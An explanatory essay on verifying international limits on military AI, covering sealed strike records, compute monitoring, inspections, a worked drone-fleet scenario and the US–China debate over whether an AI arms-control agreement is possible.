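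Monitoring computing hardware would mainly limit the development of advanced AI. War on the Rocks calls this the most straightforward limit to verify, since data centres and their power supplies are visible. Records of how a data centre used its chips would reveal more, including commercial and military secrets. States could evade monitoring by using small or hidden sites. Running a trained model also takes far less computing than training it, so a drone can carry one that data centre monitoring would miss. Monitoring may be more useful when targeting software runs in large data centres. It could show which model the staff used, but not whether the commander thought about its answer.

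States can also watch each other's exercises and exchange information about equipment and doctrine. Altmann models this on European arms control, under which states exchanged photographs of their weapons, along with the weights and gun calibres of their tanks. Observers could see whether an army trains enough operators for its drones. They would also learn something about its tactics, and the army could behave differently in a war.

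Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without permission by intercepting orders, studying doctrine and taking apart captured drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably attacked by itself, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. But many drones will have both a means of receiving commands and an AI chip, and military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Publishing the evidence can reveal how an agency obtained it, so a government may know about a violation but be unable to prove it.

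| Method | What states or companies have already done | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Recorded remote attacks and used hashes widely | Glass boxes on consoles and drones |
| Inspection of the weapon | Inspected missiles with sensors that hid permitted designs | Proving which AI model a drone is running |
| Visible limits | Banned missiles by range | Limits on armed drones |
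| Computing hardware | Run agreed checks on private AI data | A system that a great power could not break |
| Exercises and exchanges | Observed conventional forces in Europe | Applying the practice to autonomous weapons |
| Intelligence | Recovered flight data and parts from drones | A reliable test of who chose the target |

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the most important recent demonstration, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested agreed checks on private data. Each could inspect the code before it ran on data from more than one organisation, and the data was not revealed to the others. Such tests depend on features of modern chips that keep a computation secret while proving which program ran.

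The participants in that test were cooperating, and Harack warns against relying on current versions of this technology to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Purely mathematical proofs would require less trust in the chip, but they are slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a fairly small language model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of the methods it reviews need years of research, but suggests that states could verify many agreements sooner if they had enough political will.

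### A drone fleet before, during and after a war

Suppose two rival states pledge that a person will approve every strike by their attack drones. Each has 10,000 drones and 100 control consoles, and both accept sealed records.

Before a war, inspectors could count the registered drones and consoles, confirm that the glass boxes work and watch an exercise. They could also check whether the army has enough operators. Running 100 consoles in three shifts takes at least 300, so an army that had trained only 50 would have a hard time convincing inspectors that humans control its drones. Inspectors could not confirm that the drones lacked an autonomous mode or that there was no second fleet in a warehouse. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect routine inspections and intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That is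 plausible for a new type of weapon, which needs extensive testing, but less so for a software change to drones the army already has.

During a war the inspectors would be gone, and each state would have to judge from the attacks whether people were controlling the other side's strikes. If an operator needs 20 seconds to approve a strike, 100 operators can approve 300 a minute. A thousand drones hitting separate moving targets in one minute would therefore be strong evidence that people had not considered each strike. The same number of strikes on fixed buildings would prove little, because somebody could have approved the whole list of targets the day before. Kallenborn makes a similar point about drones that follow routes set in advance.

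Wreckage would often be inconclusive too, since drones with terminal guidance also carry capable computers. A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its recorder, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the console just beforehand. If the enemy jams the link, the data will not arrive. An army could then blame jamming for any missing record, even if it had cheated. Drones controlled through an optical fibre would remove much of that excuse.

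After the war, inspectors could ask for the recordings. If the state had reported 5,000 strikes and 100 of them had no human approval, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. But a state that had cheated deliberately would leave those strikes off its list. Inspectors would have to compare the list with the other side's count of hits, and wartime counts are seldom accurate.

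The delay is probably a greater weakness than the missing records. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An army that believes it is facing autonomous drones will not wait a year for the recordings before using its own. A government that expects to lose a war also has little reason to fear an investigation afterward. Sealed records would be more useful in small conflicts and isolated strikes, when a government still cares about its reputation and may want to disprove a false accusation.

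### When a state can do without proof

States obey some arms limits that nobody checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers among those that states regularly respect without any compliance measures. Most weapons under such bans offer little advantage, so a state loses little if its rival cheats.

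Automatic nuclear launch is similar in that respect, and it also endangers the state that adopts it. If the United States discovered that Russia had automated its retaliation, copying Russia would not protect any American city and would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. A state that refrains for its own safety does not need proof that its rival is doing the same, just as the United States did not need such proof when it gave up germ weapons.

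Proof of human control would still be useful in a crisis, because leaders who wrongly believed that a machine controlled the other side's missiles might misjudge which of their own actions would trigger a launch. A state with people in charge would usually want its rival to know that, unless it hoped to frighten the rival by appearing to have given up control. Inspectors could not confirm that people were in charge without seeing some of the state's most secret systems, but officials could at least explain who must approve a launch and how they handle false alarms.

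Self-interest is a less reliable safeguard for the rest of the nuclear system, because armed forces want AI to interpret warning data and prepare options, and may see more benefit than danger in it. Self-interest is also a poor safeguard for drones, because the attacker gains the speed while many of the people harmed by mistakes are on the other side. Limits on drones therefore need verification more than a limit on nuclear launch does.

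### Whether to try with China

Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept, and engineers cannot settle that for them. In 1963 the Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The two governments could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

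The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) has also scored treaties on the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest, at 58.69, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 53.74. Political conditions explained the unusual scores better than the danger of the weapons did. Inspection rights can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no such inspection has ever taken place.

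In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that the United States and China should try for an agreement now. He thinks China has good reason to fear an American cyberattack while it is behind in AI, and that its leaders might respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He also thinks the United States cannot afford an unlimited arms race, because it has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. He proposes that the two countries jointly stop the most capable models from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb.

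Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, agree that China is behind and has reason to want limits, and conclude that Washington should therefore refuse a treaty. They argue that American courts would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it and used the delay to catch up. They consider verification impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They would rather deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to American computing.

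Ferguson's main weakness is that he says little about how either country would check the other. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. China may be frightened enough to behave differently, but it could see an agreement as a way to keep it permanently behind, as Japan saw the battleship ratio. Even *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating, predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail because of the trade-off between transparency and security.

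Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not open to inspection, but their alternative, denying chips to China, depends on knowing where the chips go. They say this policy works badly at present, citing alleged smuggling through Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Technology that tracked chips well enough to enforce export controls would also make an agreement easier to verify. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year.

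Both papers are mainly about who will have the most powerful AI. A rule that people must approve nuclear launches would not slow either country's research, so Dodge and Hochberg's argument about losing a lead hardly applies to it. Their argument is stronger for drones, because a state could win battles by secretly breaking a limit on them.

The United States and China could test some verification methods before deciding whether to trust them. Altmann wants engineers to try sealed records in simulations and then in trials between states, as Britain and Norway did with methods for checking nuclear disarmament. American and Chinese engineers could fit the recorders, known as glass boxes, to commercial drones and take turns trying to cheat. Both countries would learn how easy the boxes are to fool, and neither would have to reveal a weapon or give one up.
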